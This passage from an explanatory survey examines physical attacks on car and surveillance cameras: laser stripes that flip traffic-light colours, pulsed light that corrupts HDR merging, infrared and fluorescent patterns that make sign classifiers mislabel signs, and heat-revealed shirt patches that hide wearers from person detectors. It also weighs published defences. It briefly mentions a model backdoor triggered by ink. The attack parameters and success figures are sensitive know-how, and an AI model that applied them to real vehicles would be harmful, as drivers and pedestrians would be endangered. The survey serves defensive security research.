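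Cars first locate the traffic light and then identify its colour, so the stripe must not interfere with locating the light. A stripe that covered the whole traffic light barely affected detection, but one that covered only part of it sharply reduced the detector's confidence, probably because it broke up the light's outline.

To predict the stripe's colour, Yan and colleagues used

$$X_p = \min\big(X_o + I\, f_X(\lambda),\; 255\big), \qquad X = \text{red, green, blue}$$

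$X_o$ is the original pixel value, $I$ is the laser's strength, and $f_X(\lambda)$ is the sensor's sensitivity to the laser's wavelength in each channel. The formula simplifies what a camera does by adding the light to finished pixel values instead of before white balance and the tone curve.

Suppose a green laser stripe covers a red traffic light in the image. The sensor's sensitivity to the laser is 0.6 in green and 0.1 in red and blue, and the laser's strength is 300. A lit red lamp with pixel values of (230, 40, 40) becomes (255, 220, 70), which is yellow. The dark housing, at (20, 20, 20), becomes (50, 200, 50), which is green. A stronger laser makes the lamp paler and finally white, but never green, because it can't remove the red. The attack can therefore succeed only if the newly green parts of the traffic light influence the recogniser more than the lit lamp does.

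Yan and colleagues also noticed that a strong laser in one part of the picture made the camera's white balance change the colour gains everywhere, so it could shift the colour of a traffic light that the stripe didn't touch. They expect this shift to be too small for a reliable attack.

### Two recognisers and five cameras

In the main test, the camera, laser and traffic light were stationary. Yan and colleagues placed the light in 120 arrangements of distance, position and angle for each colour and camera. They gave the pictures to two recognisers: the one in Apollo, Baidu's open self-driving platform, and a model developed for a competition run by the dashcam company Nexar. One of the cameras was an evaluation board with a sensor that they believe Tesla uses. The table gives success rates in per cent.

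| Camera | Apollo, red to green | Apollo, green to red | Nexar model, red to green | Nexar model, green to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-type sensor | 31.7 | 73.3 | 28.3 | 99.2 |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.5 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 64.0 |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.4 | 39.1 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| OPPO phone | 4.4 | 32.2 | 59.6 | 45.2 |
| OpenMV board | 17.4 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | **20.3** | **41.9** | **20.8** | **65.9** |

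For the car-type sensor, the average success rate over both recognisers was 30% from red to green and 86.25% from green to red. The paper's abstract gives these figures as the maximum. Over all cameras, red to green succeeded 20.5% of the time. The paper gives 44.95% for green to red, but the values in its table average 53.9%.

Many of the failures were still dangerous or at least disruptive. The recogniser found no traffic light at all in about a third of cases or more, depending on the recogniser and direction.

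The attack's effect depends on both the camera and the recogniser. Given the same pictures from the OPPO phone, Apollo read red as green in 4.4% of cases and the Nexar model did so in 59.6%. With the OpenMV board, the Nexar model read every green light as red, and it failed to detect the traffic light every time the light was actually red. A ranking of cameras by vulnerability would therefore depend on the recogniser used.

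Yan and colleagues suggest that the dashcams did better because of their lower image quality and wider view, which makes the traffic light smaller in the picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenMV board, with a resolution of only 320 by 240 pixels, was among the most vulnerable to the green-to-red attack. Several of the percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 120, so some arrangements must be missing from the results, and the rates for different cameras may come from different sets of scenes.

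The cameras recorded from 20 to about 45 frames a second, and a stripe stays in place only if the laser matches the camera's frame rate. Yan and colleagues conclude that the same laser signal is unlikely to work on every camera.

### Why green was easier to turn red

The best direct evidence comes from a test in which Yan and colleagues gradually changed the laser's strength and recorded how Apollo classified the light. With a red stripe over a green light, Apollo reported red with high confidence across one continuous range of strengths. With a green stripe over a red light, the attack worked only at scattered strengths and failed at those in between. An attacker who can't control the strength exactly is therefore much more likely to make a green light pass for red than the reverse.

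This explains the higher success rate but not why the recogniser tolerated so much variation in one direction. The recognisers may lean towards red when the colours conflict, perhaps because of their training data. Simple colour mixing doesn't explain this tolerance, because a red stripe can't remove the green from a lit lamp either.

An experiment in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* gives this some support. Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera. The reflectors inside the housing scattered the beam, so an unlit lamp seemed to shine. With a slowly moving camera indoors, one recogniser read green as red in 100% of frames and red as green in 86%. This attack doesn't use the rolling shutter, so the shutter can't have caused the difference. But the other recognisers had different weaknesses,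 as Autoware never read red as green and Apollo mostly kept reading green correctly.

The pattern also reversed in Yan and colleagues' most realistic test, in which a person beside the road aimed the laser at a car moving at up to 20 km/h, 40 to 80 metres away. Red-to-green attacks succeeded in 16 of 38 trials (42.1%) and green-to-red attacks in 9 of 50 (18%). If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred such tests. Green to red was easier on average in the stationary test, and for eight of its ten combinations of camera and recogniser, but this is not a general rule.

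The difficulty of aiming the laser accounts for part of the low success on the road. When the laser was mounted inside the car and could point at the camera continuously, the attack fooled Apollo over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials. The longest of these runs of frames lasted more than a second. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for tracking and synchronisation by placing a printed patch below the traffic light.

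Choosing the laser's properties with the colour model made the attack more successful. It succeeded in 14 of 20 green-to-red attempts, compared with 6 of 20 when a volunteer chose the properties by judgement.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

Pulsed light can also disturb a camera without creating a designed pattern. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones in dark areas. This merging relies on the light staying the same across the exposures.

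Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break this assumption with an attack called FLASH. They aim a pulsed light at the camera so that some exposures receive much more of it than others. If $X_b$ is what exposure $b$ would normally record, $Q_b$ is the extra light it receives, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the camera's unknown merging process, the result is

$$I = \mathcal{H}\big(X_1 + Q_1,\; X_2 + Q_2,\; \dots,\; X_n + Q_n\big)$$

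In a hypothetical example, a camera combines exposures of 1 and 16 milliseconds. A dark surface gives 10 units in the short exposure and 160 in the long one, so both work out to 10 units per millisecond. A flash then adds 90 units to the long exposure alone, raising it to 15.6 units per millisecond. One camera might average the two and produce a brighter picture, while another might treat the long exposure as overexposed, discard it and keep only the dark, noisy short one.

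Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dark room, with the light two metres away. They compared FLASH with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. The table gives the median change in brightness, then the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than in the comparison.

| Camera | Against steady light | Against random flashes |
|---|---|---|
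| iPhone 16 Pro | +214% / 50.0% | +10% / 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −43% / 33.7% | −47% / 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +318% / 0.0% | +162% / 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +351% / 0.0% | +4% / 0.0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159% / 0.0% | −7% / 0.0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −5% / 0.0% | −5% / 0.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | −42% / 1.0% | +269% / 6.3% |

FLASH mainly changes brightness rather than hue, but it shows how differently cameras can process the same light. The Wyze camera's images often went dark, the Raspberry Pi AI Camera's became much brighter, and the iPhone's alternated between bright and nearly black. The overall brightness of the onn camera's images hardly changed, but the contrast between the test object and its background was 48.8% lower than under steady light.

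"Darker" here mostly means darker than the same room with a lamp shining steadily at the camera. On the Wyze camera, a typical frame had a brightness of 9.0 out of 255 under FLASH, 68.2 under steady light and 11.2 with no added light, so the attack left the picture slightly darker than the unlit room. The camera switched on its spotlight or night mode in all 10 FLASH trials and none of the 20 comparison trials, evidently because it measured the scene as too dark.

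Between 27% and 30% of frames from the camera without HDR were at least 50% darker than in the comparisons, so pulsed light can disturb a camera even when it doesn't merge exposures. Automatic exposure and the rolling shutter are possible causes. In a test with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device, in a parked car, some frames contained a dark horizontal band, which looks more like a rolling-shutter effect than a merging error. Near-black frames were the only effect that distinguished the HDR cameras from the one without HDR, but they were much rarer and occurred on just three of the six HDR cameras.

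In the parked car, the image area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. The device's display stopped showing a path, but Domeke and colleagues couldn't observe what its driving software had detected.

The attack also needs near darkness. In an otherwise unlit room, it changed the median brightness of the iPhone's image by about 60 levels out of 255. At 27 lux, which is still dim for a room, the change was about 6 levels.

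### Changing the shutter

A global shutter prevents the stripes. Köhler and colleagues created stripes in all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, but not in the one camera with a global shutter. A strong laser can still blind a global-shutter camera or tint a whole frame, because the light reaches the sensor. A global shutter would also not stop FLASH, which depends on differences between exposures rather than between rows.

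Yan and colleagues propose two cheaper changes, one of which is to expose the rows in random order. A flash then affects rows scattered over the picture, and in a simulation the stripe broke up into thin lines. The survey of car-camera attacks by Kühr and colleagues also lists random readout among the published defences. However, random readout would make the edges of moving objects look frayed. Something that crosses the picture at 600 pixels a second moves 18 pixels during a readout of 30 milliseconds. An ordinary rolling shutter makes it lean, but with random order its neighbouring rows could be up to 18 pixels out of line.

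The other proposal keeps the rows in order but starts each frame at a random row, which makes the stripe jump from place to place. This should work well against a single stripe that has to cover a traffic light, but probably less well against patterns designed for any starting position. Sayles and colleagues' sequence succeeded in 84% of photographs without synchronisation, and similar stripes without timing control caused a wrong label in 54.5% of frames on the road. A random start would make the wrong labels change from frame to frame, which helps only if the car's software checks that labels are consistent between frames.

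A longer exposure also blurs the stripes, and some cameras already use one so that LED lamps don't seem to flicker. But longer exposures increase motion blur, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 centimetres in 1/250 of a second. None of these researchers tested longer exposures as a defence on a moving car.

Guo and colleagues suggest comparing several cameras, because stripes timed for one usually don't fit another with a different frame rate, exposure or lens. But they note that Apollo gives priority to its telephoto camera for traffic lights and uses the wide-angle one as a backup. In such a system, fooling the main camera may be enough. They also propose training the recogniser on striped images, but did not test this.

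Software that looks for sudden changes between frames can miss the stripes. When Köhler and colleagues set a threshold that caused no false alarms on normal video, one measure of image similarity detected every attack that blinded the camera but only 6.55% of the rolling-shutter attacks in the hardest case. They developed a detector that uses the object-recognition network's internal features instead.

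For FLASH, Domeke and colleagues propose checking the exposures before the camera merges them. Their filter compares each exposure's brightness with its normal or recent value and leaves out any that deviate too much. In a simulation with three exposures, it rejected the corrupted one in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the final picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

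The test favoured the filter. All the scenes were at night, and the simulated attack corrupted only the longest exposure in every case. An attacker who corrupts two of the three exposures, or keeps the change just below the threshold, might get past the filter. A car driving out of a tunnel could also trigger it by mistake. The unoptimised program added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. It also needs the separate exposures, which the commercial cameras in the study don't provide.

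## Infrared light and fluorescent ink

Infrared light is even harder to notice than fast flicker, because the eye doesn't respond to it at all. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while the silicon in a camera sensor responds up to about 1000. A photosite counts photons without recording their wavelength, so infrared light simply adds to the total:

$$\phi_i = \int_{\text{visible}} e\,r\,c_i\,d\lambda \;+\; \int_{\text{infrared}} e\,r\,c_i\,d\lambda$$

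The sensor's red, green and blue filters separate visible light fairly well, but all three let through some infrared, which the ISP processes as if it were visible light. In this example with invented numbers, a grey surface reflects enough infrared to add 0.10 to each channel, and the camera applies gains of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.8 and a gamma of 2.2.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
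| With infrared | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| After white balance | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Pixel values | 168 | 148 | 164 |

Without the infrared, all three pixel values would be about 123. The infrared makes the surface look brighter and slightly magenta, because white balance amplifies red and blue more than green. Two surfaces that look identical to a person can therefore have different colours in the recording, an extreme case of metamerism.

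The tint that infrared light leaves in an image depends on the camera. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, in *Invisible Reflections* (2024), report purple, magenta and orange tints. With one of their cameras, the same laser looked orange in bright surroundings and purple in dim ones.

An infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor removes the second integral and therefore the tint. Most consumer cameras have one because it makes colours more accurate, but some car makers leave it out so that the camera records more light at night.

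Sources disagree about how many cars lack the filter. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) says that most modern vehicles often don't have one. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that most commercial cameras do, which makes infrared attacks easy to counter. Each claim favours the attack in its own paper, since Zimmer and colleagues use infrared light and Yuan and colleagues use ink that glows in visible colours. The usual example of a car without the filter is the Tesla Model 3, for which both Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues cite the same 2021 study, *I Can See the Light*. Sato and colleagues add that manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cars have the filter, so nobody outside the industry can say how many cars are exposed.

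### A laser spot on a traffic sign

In *WIP* (2023), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues published the first results of an attack that shines a round infrared laser spot on a sign. They photographed real signs with and without the spot and calculated how much it changed each colour channel. Because the change depended on the surface underneath, they measured it separately on each of the sign's colours. They then used software to add the change to a picture of the sign at many positions and find the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right label.

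With the real laser aimed at the chosen position, the classifiers mislabelled a stop sign and a speed limit sign in all 40 photographs of each. When the researchers aimed at random positions, the error rates were 6.75% for the stop sign and 34% for the speed limit sign. The position matters, but the 40 photographs were ten consecutive frames against each of four backgrounds, so they amount to little more than four independent trials.

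In the full paper, the search also covers the spot's diameter $D$ and the laser's power $P$:

$$\min_{D,\,P,\,x_b,\,y_b}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[p_y\big(t(X)\big)\Big]$$

$X$ is the simulated picture with the spot centred at $(x_b, y_b)$, $t$ is a random change such as noise, rotation or brightness, and $p_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model gives any wrong label or fails to detect the sign.

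Sato and colleagues couldn't photograph every combination of size and power, so they filled the gaps with a neural network made for generating intermediate video frames. Averaging two photographs wouldn't give a realistic result, because it smooths away speckle, the random grain of bright and dark dots that laser light forms on a rough surface. Attacks made with the network succeeded in every trial on four combinations of sign and classifier. Ordinary mathematical interpolation did nearly as well, succeeding in 100% of trials on three of them and 80% on the fourth.

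Indoors, the optimised spot fooled all eight combinations of sign and model in every trial. With the stop sign, a randomly aimed spot fooled one model in 20% of trials and never fooled the other three. With the speed limit sign, it succeeded in 10%, 60%, 64% and 100% of trials, depending on the model. Optimisation can't have helped against the model with the 100% rate, which was also poor at finding signs in ordinary pictures.

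Sato and colleagues tested the attack on four cameras: two car cameras, a Raspberry Pi camera and a webcam. They had removed the infrared-cut filter from at least one. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in 15 of 16 combinations of camera, sign and classifier, and 90% of the time in the other. However, the wrong label often differed from the simulation's prediction, and for the speed limit sign with the Raspberry Pi camera, the prediction was never right. In example pictures from the four cameras, the same stop sign was classified as "yield", "no U-turn", "no entry" and "traffic signals". The differences in tint are therefore probably a problem only for an attacker who needs a particular label rather than any error.

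Sato and colleagues computed the attack at 100 lux and tested it at light levels from 50 to 300 lux. It always worked on the speed limit sign, but on the stop sign its success rate dropped sharply above 230 lux. They attribute the difference to contrast, since the spot stands out more on the white sign than on the red one.

Outdoors, they drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, filming with one of the car cameras. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which the classifier was wrong, with the range over the three speeds.

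| Conditions | Stop sign, first classifier | Stop sign, second classifier | Speed limit sign, two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 85–99 | 99–100 |
| Day | 91–100 | 80–88 | 100 |

The ambient light at the site averaged 120 lux at night and 982 lux by day. Sato and colleagues expect the attack to fail in direct sunshine, which is many times brighter, unless the laser is dangerously powerful. The laser was also closer to the sign by day, so the two rows don't isolate the effect of ambient light.

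The attack on the stop sign has other limits. One detector missed the sign in every trial at 6 metres, the distance for which the attack was computed, but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Sato and colleagues also tried the attacks on classifiers with a different architecture. Those on the stop sign worked in only one of six combinations, while those on the speed limit sign worked in all six. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model therefore has a much better chance with the white speed limit sign than with the red stop sign.

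### A pattern from a film

A single spot gives the attacker little control over which wrong label results. Zimmer and colleagues gained more control by placing a transparent film with a printed pattern in front of an infrared lamp, like a slide in a projector. The printed squares block the infrared light, so the matching parts of the sign keep their normal colours while the rest takes on a tint.

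The model of the tint has one factor per channel:

$$IR_c = VIS_c + \rho_c\, VIS_{red}, \qquad x' = x \odot P + IR(x) \odot (1-P)$$

$VIS_c$ is the pixel value in channel $c$ under ambient light alone, and $IR_c$ is the value with the lamp on. $P$ is 1 where a square blocks the lamp and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The red value appears in every channel because, in this model, a surface reflects infrared in proportion to how much red it reflects. This is a rough assumption, because some inks that look black reflect infrared well.

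Zimmer and colleagues estimated $\rho_c$ from pairs of photographs taken at 100 to 6000 lux. It was largest for red and shrank as the ambient light got brighter. For example, with invented values of 0.40 for red, 0.15 for green and 0.20 for blue, a light grey of (180, 180, 180) becomes (252, 207, 216), a clear pink. If brighter surroundings cut these values to a quarter, the grey becomes (198, 187, 189), which is barely tinted.

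The attacker needs to know only the confidence scores that the classifier returns. For a target label $t$, the search minimises

$$\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x')$$

where $f_i$ is the confidence in label $i$. The result is negative once the target has the highest confidence. The search starts with squares in random places, moves some of them, and keeps the move only if the result falls.

The following success rates, in per cent, come from simulations that used German traffic signs for the three classification attacks and an international set of signs for the detector.

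| Ambient light (lux) | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| 2000 | 92.5 | 69.2 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| 3000 | 81.4 | 57.2 | 89.0 | 99.2 |
| 4000 | 41.1 | 15.1 | 67.9 | 95.4 |
| 5000 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 28.6 | 84.5 |

The success rate of targeted attacks drops sharply between 3000 and 5000 lux, but attacks that hide the sign from the detector still mostly work. A weak tint may be enough to lower a detector's confidence but not to make one sign resemble another. A stronger lamp would raise the light level at which targeted attacks fail.

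For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues chose one pair of signs for each kind of attack and printed ten patterns for it. They ran the stationary tests at about 1000 lux, and no physical test exceeded 1100 lux. In the moving tests, each video frame counts as a trial.

| Test | To a lower limit | To a higher limit | Stop sign to a speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
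| Indoors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outdoors | 90 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Car at 10 km/h | 99.4 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Car at 30 km/h | 98.0 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 85.7 |

In the stationary tests, the 100% rate comes from only ten patterns, so it is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The moving tests are more impressive because the targeted attacks kept producing the same wrong label as the car approached. In one video of 163 frames, the label flickered only once, so software that looks for inconsistent labels would have had little to detect.

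Although the untargeted attack has the easier goal, it did worse from the moving car than the attack that aimed for a lower speed limit. The search stops as soon as it succeeds, so an easy goal may produce a pattern with little margin for blur and changing angles. The attacks also used different signs, which could explain the difference.

The success rate of the attack meant to make the sign read as a higher speed limit dropped to 60–70% when the camera was 7 to 9 metres away and most nearly in line with the sign, where the lamp's reflection was strongest.

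Most of these tests used a Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared-cut filter, because such a filter makes the pattern disappear completely. With a car camera that is also sensitive to infrared, nine of ten patterns still produced the target label indoors. Zimmer and colleagues expect similar results with other unfiltered sensors, because these respond to infrared in much the same way. That is plausible for a pattern of tinted and untinted squares, which may depend more on contrast than on the exact tint, but the tint varied a lot across Sato and colleagues' four cameras.

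### Moving infrared patterns

The film's pattern is fixed once printed. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr and colleagues use a display whose pattern can be changed or switched off by remote control. Infrared LEDs rotate quickly in front of the sign, and the camera merges their light into a circle or separate sectors. When the LEDs are off, the rotating parts are hard to see.

The camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts for at least one rotation:

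$$t_{exp} \ge \frac{1}{f_{rot}}$$

where $f_{rot}$ is the number of rotations per second. At an exposure of 1/500 of a second, typical for a car camera in daylight, the display would need to rotate 500 times a second, or 30,000 times a minute. Kühr and colleagues therefore rule out bright daylight, whatever the strength of the LEDs. A flickering lamp has the opposite requirement, since its stripes need a short exposure.

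The attack is untargeted. A simulation tries many positions for the display and counts the wrong labels at each one. Kühr and colleagues then filmed the real sign for 30 seconds at each distance and counted the share of misclassified frames. The table gives these percentages for a full circle 30 centimetres wide in indoor tests.

| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
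| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 40.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed limit, ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 100 | 56.0 |
| Speed limit, ConvNeXt small | 4.1 | 83.5 | 100 | 100 |

Only the display moved, so each video is closer to one independent trial than to hundreds. Both classifiers labelled every frame correctly with the LEDs off, so the mounting did not cause the errors.

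Ten other models, eight classifiers and two detectors, made far fewer errors on the stop sign at close range. At 5 metres, the circle caused errors in at most 8% of frames for each model. At 20 metres, eight of the ten made errors in every frame, but one of those eight also made errors with the LEDs off. In a test from a car approaching a speed limit sign at up to 10 km/h, with a smaller display, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 98% across seven classifiers and five runs.

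Some of the success at long range may depend little on the optimised position. Kühr and colleagues also deliberately put the display in a bad place on the stop sign. This caused almost no errors at 5 metres, but at 20 metres it caused errors in 24–100% of frames, depending on the classifier and the shape. From far away, the sign covers so few pixels that a bright light anywhere on it may hide enough to confuse a classifier.

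The camera recorded the infrared as magenta, which may have helped the attack. Kühr and colleagues built a second display with visible LEDs and showed circles of different colours in front of the stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused errors in every frame at every distance and brightness, while red, green and yellow ones caused none at 5 metres. A camera that records infrared as red might therefore be harder to fool with the infrared display. The researchers didn't test this, because they used only one type of sensor in their infrared experiments.

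### Ink that glows in visible colours

Fluorescent ink reverses the approach by turning invisible light from a lamp into visible light that reaches the camera. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Fluorescent Veil*, put transparent ink on a traffic sign and made the ink glow with an ultraviolet lamp. An ink molecule absorbs an ultraviolet photon, loses part of the energy as heat, and emits the rest as a photon of longer wavelength.

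The usual sensor equation assumes that a surface returns light at the wavelength it receives, so fluorescence needs an additional term:

$$\phi_i = \int \big(e(\lambda)\,r(\lambda) + k\,m(\lambda)\big)\,c_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is the ink's emission spectrum, and $k$ grows with the amount of ultraviolet light the ink absorbs. Changing the lamp's wavelength changes $k$ but not the shape of $m$, so the lamp affects only the brightness of the emitted light, while its hue depends on the ink. The emitted light is visible, so it passes through an infrared-cut filter, and the attack works on cameras that are immune to infrared attacks.

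The camera records the ink's glow in visible colours, so a person looking at the sign can see it too, which makes the attack easier to notice. According to the project page for *The Fluorescent Veil*, drivers don't detect an anomaly when the glowing ink makes a model read a blank sign as a stop sign. Since the glow is visible, this can only mean that drivers don't recognise it as an attack, and a demonstration by the attack's inventors is weak evidence for that. The ink also becomes slightly visible without the lamp, with an opacity of up to 10% within five days.

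*ITPATCH*, an earlier version of the paper, models the ink as one or more circles, each with a position, radius, colour and opacity. It mixes each circle's colour with the picture in proportion to the opacity, as in the model for stickers on a lens. It then converts the picture to LAB space and raises the lightness of the whole sign, with a larger increase where there is ink. A search adjusts the circles using only the victim model's outputs. It averages over simulated viewing conditions and penalises large inked areas.

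Blending is a rough substitute for the additive equation. Suppose a pure blue circle with 80% opacity covers a red surface with pixel values of (200, 30, 30). The blend gives (40, 6, 210), which is blue. But glowing ink can't remove the red light that the surface reflects, so adding the same amount of blue gives roughly (200, 30, 234), which is magenta. The blend should be most accurate in near darkness, where the surface reflects little light and the ink's own colour dominates.

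The search could also choose colours that no ink can emit. Yuan and colleagues tested 27 colours in simulation, including black, which worked worst and doesn't exist as a fluorescent colour. Light blue worked best against one classifier and yellow against another, so the best colour depends on the classifier. The real inks came in 16 colours, which form the attack's gamut.

In simulation, Yuan and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 99–100% of cases on the classifier they were computed for, and in 69–95% on other classifiers. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the picture correctly without the ultraviolet light and incorrectly with it.

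For the physical tests, the front cameras of a Tesla Model Y filmed the signs, and recognition models on a computer analysed the videos. The results therefore apply to the car's cameras but not to Tesla's own software. In low light, the attack succeeded at least 98.31% of the time when the goal was to make a model mislabel a sign or detect one that wasn't there, and at least 87.81% when the goal was to hide a sign. Yuan and colleagues suggest attacking between 4 p.m. and midnight. Brighter surroundings weaken the attack for the same reason they weaken a projector.

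The attack still succeeded at least 96.72% of the time against five common defences. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of ink to trigger a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model during training.

### Filters and detectors

Kühr and colleagues ran the clearest test of the infrared-cut filter. They filmed the same display with the same type of sensor, with and without the filter. Both classifiers were wrong in every frame without the filter. Adding it made the pattern invisible, and both classifiers were then right in every frame, with an average confidence of about 93%.

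Cars already on the road would need a modified or replaced camera to use the filter. The filter also reduces the light available at night, and Zimmer and colleagues argue that infrared helps cameras detect lane markings. Some cameras move the filter aside in the dark, but then they lose the protection when infrared attacks work best. Newer sensor designs aim to give accurate colours by day while staying sensitive to infrared at night, so they would also be vulnerable at night. Zimmer and colleagues also tried infrared-absorbing films on the signs, but these made the signs harder to recognise in ordinary light.

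The other defences use software. Sato and colleagues look for regions that have both the false colour of infrared and the fine grain of laser speckle. Kühr and colleagues look for overexposed regions whose surroundings contain more very bright red and blue pixels than very bright green ones. Zimmer and colleagues count the separate shapes that a segmentation model, Segment Anything, finds on a sign, because their adversarial pattern adds many edges.

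| Defence | Attack | Attacks stopped | False alarms | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared-cut filter | Moving patterns | 100% | – | yes |
| Speckle detector, day | Laser spot | 96% | 2.7% | no |
| Speckle detector, night | Laser spot | 92% | 6.7% | no |
| Bright-colour detector | Moving patterns | 55–99% | below 0.1% | no |
| Shape counting, stationary camera | Film | 98% | 0% | no |
| Shape counting, moving car | Film | 75% | about 3% | no |

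The two colour-based detectors depend on the camera, because each sensor gives infrared its own tint. A manufacturer would have to measure that tint for every camera model and, for the speckle detector, in different light as well. The speckle detector doesn't work against lamps and LEDs, because their light doesn't produce the strong speckle of a laser. Its false alarm rate of 2.7%, or about one in every 37 ordinary signs, is also too high for a car.

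The abstract by Zimmer and colleagues gives the performance of shape counting as an F1 score of up to 99%. F1 combines precision $p$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $r$, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,p\,r}{p + r}$$

The 99% F1 score is for 454 pictures from stationary cameras, 400 of which showed an attack. A detector that raised an alarm for every picture would therefore have an F1 of 94%, with 88% precision and 100% recall. On pictures from the moving car, shape counting scored 85%, while raising an alarm every time would have scored 83%. The detector is much more useful than this comparison suggests, because it rarely raises a false alarm. The rates in the table describe it better than F1 does.

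The threshold is a greater weakness. Zimmer and colleagues set it at 22 shapes for the stationary pictures and 9 for those taken from the car, where many signs were small and far away. They chose each threshold using the same pictures they measured performance on, so results on new pictures would probably be worse. A working system would also have to adjust the threshold to the size of the sign.

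Zimmer and colleagues also tested three general defences in simulation. Two image-smoothing methods reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 95.2% to 67.7% and 61.8%, and adversarial training reduced it to 62.9%. They compare these figures with the 25.3% of attacks that got past shape counting in the moving car, but this mixes results from simulated and real pictures.

Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the label stays the same. For some kinds of picture, this can guarantee the right answer against any patch up to a certain size. On traffic signs, however, it lowered average accuracy from 95% to 82% when the signs were unaltered and from 29% to 4% when they had a simulated laser spot. The method relies on objects staying recognisable when partly covered, but covering one digit of a speed limit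 sign can remove the only difference between that sign and another.

None of the three new detectors was tested against a pattern designed to evade it. An attacker could try to evade shape counting by using fewer squares. In simulation at 2000 lux, reducing the number of squares from 192 to 16 still caused a wrong label in 86.9% of cases, although the success rate of attacks targeting the lowest speed-limit label fell from 92.5% to 57.1%. Counting shapes might therefore make targeted attacks harder but leave many untargeted ones undetected.

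## Clothing and screens that change colour

Fluorescent ink hides a pattern until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. Heat-sensitive dye can hide a pattern that appears when warmed, without a lamp. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a T-shirt that looks plain black when cool. A heater in the shirt reveals a coloured patch on the chest that is meant to hide the wearer from a person detector. The heat also changes how the wearer appears in thermal camera images.

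Thermal infrared is not the near-infrared light that silicon sensors pick up. Every warm object emits it, most strongly at a wavelength of about $2898/T$ micrometres, where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. For cloth at 30 °C (303 K) that is 9.6 micrometres, nearly ten times the longest wavelength silicon can record. A thermal camera uses a different kind of sensor and measures one number per pixel, which depends on the emitted power

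$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates, and $\sigma$ is a constant. Cloth at 32 °C emits about 10% more than cloth at 25 °C. The outline of the heated area affects this camera's image, but the colours of the patch have no direct effect.

### A dye with two states

The dye can only be black or nearly clear. All the other colours come from a finished patch in a separate layer underneath, which the dye hides when it is black and reveals when it is clear. Each tiny capsule of dye contains a solvent. While the solvent is solid, the dye molecules stay bound to a second chemical and look black. When the solvent melts, the two separate and the colour disappears. In tests of the dye, the colour faded from full strength to nothing between 28 and 32 °C. It returned at temperatures about 3 °C lower,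 so a shirt that has just cleared stays clear for a while as it cools.

Light crosses the dye layer twice, on the way in and on the way out. If the cleared layer transmits a share $\tau$ of the light on each pass, a colour with reflectance $r$ appears as $\tau^2 r$. A layer that still absorbed 10% on each pass would remove 19% of the light. An equal loss in all three channels only darkens the patch, but a yellowish residue would also shift its hues. Long and colleagues varied brightness, rotation, blur and size in their simulation but not hue, and they don't compare the revealed patch with the same patch without dye.

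The narrow temperature range is probably a bigger problem. Skin is usually warmer than 32 °C, as is black cloth in summer sunshine, so the pattern could appear when the wearer doesn't want it. A different solvent would raise the threshold, but Long and colleagues report no tests in hot weather.

The pattern began to show after 30 seconds of heating and was complete after 50. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 70 metres in 50 seconds. A camera with a long view would therefore record the wearer before and during the change, and software that tracks people from frame to frame could use that footage to follow them.

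### Outline first, colours second

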